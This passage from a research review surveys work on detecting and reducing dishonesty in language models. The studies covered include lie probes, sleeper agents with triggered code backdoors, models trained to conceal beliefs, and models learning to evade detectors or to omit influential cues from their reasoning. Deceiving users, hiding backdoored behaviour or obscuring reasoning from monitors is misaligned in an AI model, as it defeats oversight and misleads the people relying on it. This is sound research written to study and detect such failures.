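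The probe probably picks up both what is true and what the model is about to say. In an honest model, these nearly always coincide, so a probe trained on that model can't distinguish them. When the model starts to bluff, the signal for the coming answer rises on every false conclusion, while the signal for truth still separates true conclusions from false ones. An honesty fix could move the scores the other way, so researchers need to report both the ranking and the cutoff.

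### One truth direction or several

A lie probe is more useful for checking a fix if it also detects kinds of dishonesty that the fix did not cover. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind detect others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and moral judgments. They also used existing tests in which a model lies in pursuit of a goal, for example to conceal insider trading.

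To study sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography of a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where it kept its own.

Probes trained on any of the five types of statement worked well on the others and on some of the goal-directed lies, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions that range from some that work across all these domains to some that work in only one. However, the joint probe learned from labelled examples of sycophancy, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of lie.

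Another possible explanation for the failure on sycophantic lies is that a model unsure of an answer simply defers to someone who claims a PhD in the subject. Its activations would then not mark the new answer as false, and a truth probe shouldn't flag it. The dataset identifies lies by a change of answer, so it can't fully separate them from changes of mind. Pandey found that the heads shared by sycophancy and judgments of falsehood also partly overlap with those for instructed lying. But Pandey labelled prompts by whether the user's claim was wrong, so those results don't settle whether sycophantic answers are lies either.

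Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probe directions. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space equally, although activations vary a lot along some and hardly at all along others. Their version weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The two probes rank most examples in nearly the same order even though their directions are perpendicular.

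Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low ordinary cosine similarity between the directions found before and after a fix is therefore poor evidence that the fix reorganized the model's internal representations.

Post-training separated the direction for sycophantic lies from the directions for other types of truth. In base versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That explanation is doubtful for factual questions, because base models drop correct answers at least as often as chat models when they can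 parse the prompt format. Whether or not post-training makes a model lie less, it can make a truth probe worse at detecting the model's sycophantic lies.

Steering gave different results from probing. Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter chat model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small (0.05 changes the odds by about 5%), but they suggest that the direction that best detects many kinds of lies doesn't make the model more truthful.

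Dishonest behaviour may be just as divided. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training on a model's own false reasoning usually had nearly the same downstream effects as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the model knew transferred only weakly to unrelated dishonesty. If there is no single disposition to lie, a fix may have to address several tendencies separately.

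### Sleeper agents and later lie probes

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known experiments on hidden behaviour that survives safety training. They trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the unsafe behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour in tests. This is a clear case of masking, although the researchers had built in the trigger on purpose.

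In a follow-up, researchers at Anthropic looked for the hidden behaviour in the models' activations. They recorded the activations when a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" and when it was answered "no", and built a probe from the contrast. The probe predicted well which prompts would set off the bad behaviour, across several base models, triggers and training methods. They also found that the difference between safe and triggering prompts stood out strongly in the activations. They left open whether deception that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

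Researchers have since questioned whether models built to lie really lie. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might now represent that as true, or it might have learned the sentence as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models built to lie and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a model has only a reflex, testing an honesty fix on it would show only how to remove that reflex.

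Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check in the written reasoning. They gave an ordinary model a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected its answers, had another model edit them for consistency, and trained the first model on the edited answers without the system prompt. One of the resulting models treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but when a user asked whether it knew their gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it did and then denied it in its answer.

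The researchers tested lie detectors on these models and on models they had only prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so that guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs appeared there.

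*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for probes. Across eight models with hidden goals, four kinds of probe had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91. All four did worst, at 0.60 to 0.64, on a model that deliberately underperformed in mathematics. Part of the difference from Cooney and colleagues' results may come from the measures, since balanced accuracy depends on a cutoff and AUROC doesn't. The researchers also trained these probes on activations from the hidden-goal models. This suggests retraining the probe after a fix, although a successful fix leaves few lies to train it on. Detecting lies from the models' own answers to a follow-up question worked about as well as using the main probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91.

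### Training models to be honest

Honesty training changes behaviour. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (Anthropic, 2025) compared honesty and lie-detection methods in five settings where models made statements they believed to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. When asked separately whether their statements were lies, the models identified the lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. This suggests that models that lied largely had the information they needed to answer honestly.

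A successor study, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), examined dishonesty that the researchers had not built in themselves. They used Qwen3 models, whose developers trained them to avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, which shows they had the facts. The researchers collected 90 questions on censored topics and scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

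Their honesty training used conversations unrelated to the censored topics. In some, a system prompt encouraged deception and the assistant answered honestly anyway, and in others the assistant admitted to an earlier deception. This training was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers about the censored topics, as was having the model continue plain text without the usual chat markers. The plain-text result suggests that the censorship depends partly on the chat format. But the text also contrasted a censored AI with an "Unbiased AI", so its content may have mattered as much as its format.

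Here the developers' own training suppresses truthful answers, and the honesty training partly restores them, though no method eliminated false answers completely. The best way to detect the falsehoods was to ask the model to classify its own answers. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did nearly as well, unlike in Cooney and colleagues' results on models trained to lie. But Casademunt and colleagues treat honesty training and lie detection as separate tools, so these results don't show what the training changed inside the models.

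A developer could combine the two tools by letting a lie detector choose which answers to reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, did this with 65,000 paired examples and found that a model may become honest or learn to evade the detector. *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes a similar split when developers train a coding model against a probe of its activations. The outcome seems to depend on how training uses the detector. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a finding by Fel and colleagues that an existing probe stays largely reliable when training uses only its score, without adjusting the weights directly to change what the probe measures.

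Tang and Khanna measured both behaviour and activations before and after their fixes, and found that brief retraining largely undid the fixes. These results came mainly from prompts that told the model to agree with the user, but Tang and Khanna also tested prompts that gave the model a persona with a reason to misstate a fact. Training the models to answer as they would without pressure cut these lies from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in the DeepSeek model.

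The fix did not extend to every kind of dishonesty. In a simulated trading firm, versions of it trained partly on the persona prompts reduced how often the models made illegal insider trades, which gave them fewer occasions to lie. No version made the models less likely to conceal a trade once they had made it.

Training QwQ on only 90 persona examples, none involving sycophancy, lowered its deceptive agreement from 66.6% to 7.4%. This also seems to point to a tendency shared across kinds of dishonesty, but both kinds of pressure came through the system prompt, and the fix taught the models to give less weight to system prompts in general. The table compares the models before training, after this same-answer fix, and after the second fix, which has them note the pressure in their reasoning.

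| | QwQ: before | Same answer | Pressure noted | DeepSeek: before | Same answer | Pressure noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 50.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 25 |
| Harmless instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% | 82.4% | 54.8% | 81.4% |
| Reasoning mentions the user | 99.8% | 34% | 99.4% | 91.1% | 14% | 97.8% |

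In the test on secrets, the system prompt included an instruction to keep something quiet for a good reason, such as a surprise party. After the same-answer fix, the models often revealed the secret or stepped out of their role. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect it because they contain no system prompt. A model can therefore score much higher on a narrow measure of honesty because it has stopped using the part of the prompt with the instruction to lie.

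### When the reasoning leaves out the cue

The last row of the table points to a different failure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or programs monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. If training removes mentions of the user's opinion faster than it removes the opinion's influence, the reasoning becomes a less accurate account of what determined the answer.

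Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this with BCT, the output version of consistency training, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on prompts with one type of cue, an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models on very difficult multiple-choice questions with that cue and five others.

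Openness was measured as how often the response mentioned the cue, counting only the questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the cued option. Suppose a cue switches 40 answers before training, and the reasoning mentions it in 30 of them. After training, it switches 20 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 4. The cue's influence has halved, but the number of mentions a monitor would count has fallen by 87%.

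BCT made both models mention the cue much less often, for the trained cue and on average for the new ones. In GPT OSS, this happened even though BCT did not significantly reduce the average influence of the new cues. Mentions fell because the model wrote its target response to a prompt that had no cue, so the target never mentions one, and any mention in training lowers the model's score. A comparison with control models trained on two copies of the uncued prompt showed that fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop in mentions.

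BCT could lower the rate at which the model mentions the cue without teaching it to hide anything. Imran and colleagues drew one answer with the cue and one without it, and on questions this hard a model may switch to the cued option by chance. The model has no reason to mention the cue after such a switch, and chance switches make up a larger share of all switches as the cue's real influence falls. BCT may also have corrected mainly the answers in which the model had openly deferred to the user.

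Results from RMCT, the researchers' proposed remedy, make these explanations less likely. RMCT bases its reward only on how often the model chooses the cued option, so it does not directly constrain the reasoning. It reduced the influence of new cues at least as much as BCT did, without significantly reducing mentions of any of them, and in GPT OSS it increased those mentions on average. It was not a complete remedy, because GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue significantly less often after RMCT too. Rewarding only the answer can still change the reasoning if certain answers tend to occur with certain reasoning.

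Imran and colleagues call this failure obfuscation. Unlike in masking, the cue still influences the answer, but the model doesn't mention it in its explanation. Comparing answers with and without the cue is enough to detect obfuscation, whereas detecting masking requires changing the conditions or intervening inside the model. A fix can also produce both, by suppressing the influence of some cues and only the mention of others.

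Obfuscation is not necessarily dishonesty as defined above, because a model that leaves out a cue has not asserted anything false. Researchers in a 2026 Anthropic fellowship project on lie detectors make the general point that these detectors score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A lie probe could therefore miss obfuscation entirely.

Tang and Khanna's second fix addresses the omission more directly. But the passage it adds to the reasoning comes from a few prepared phrasings, and a model could learn to recite it whether or not the pressure affects its answer. Tang and Khanna did not test whether a monitor detects pressure as reliably from the new reasoning as from the original.
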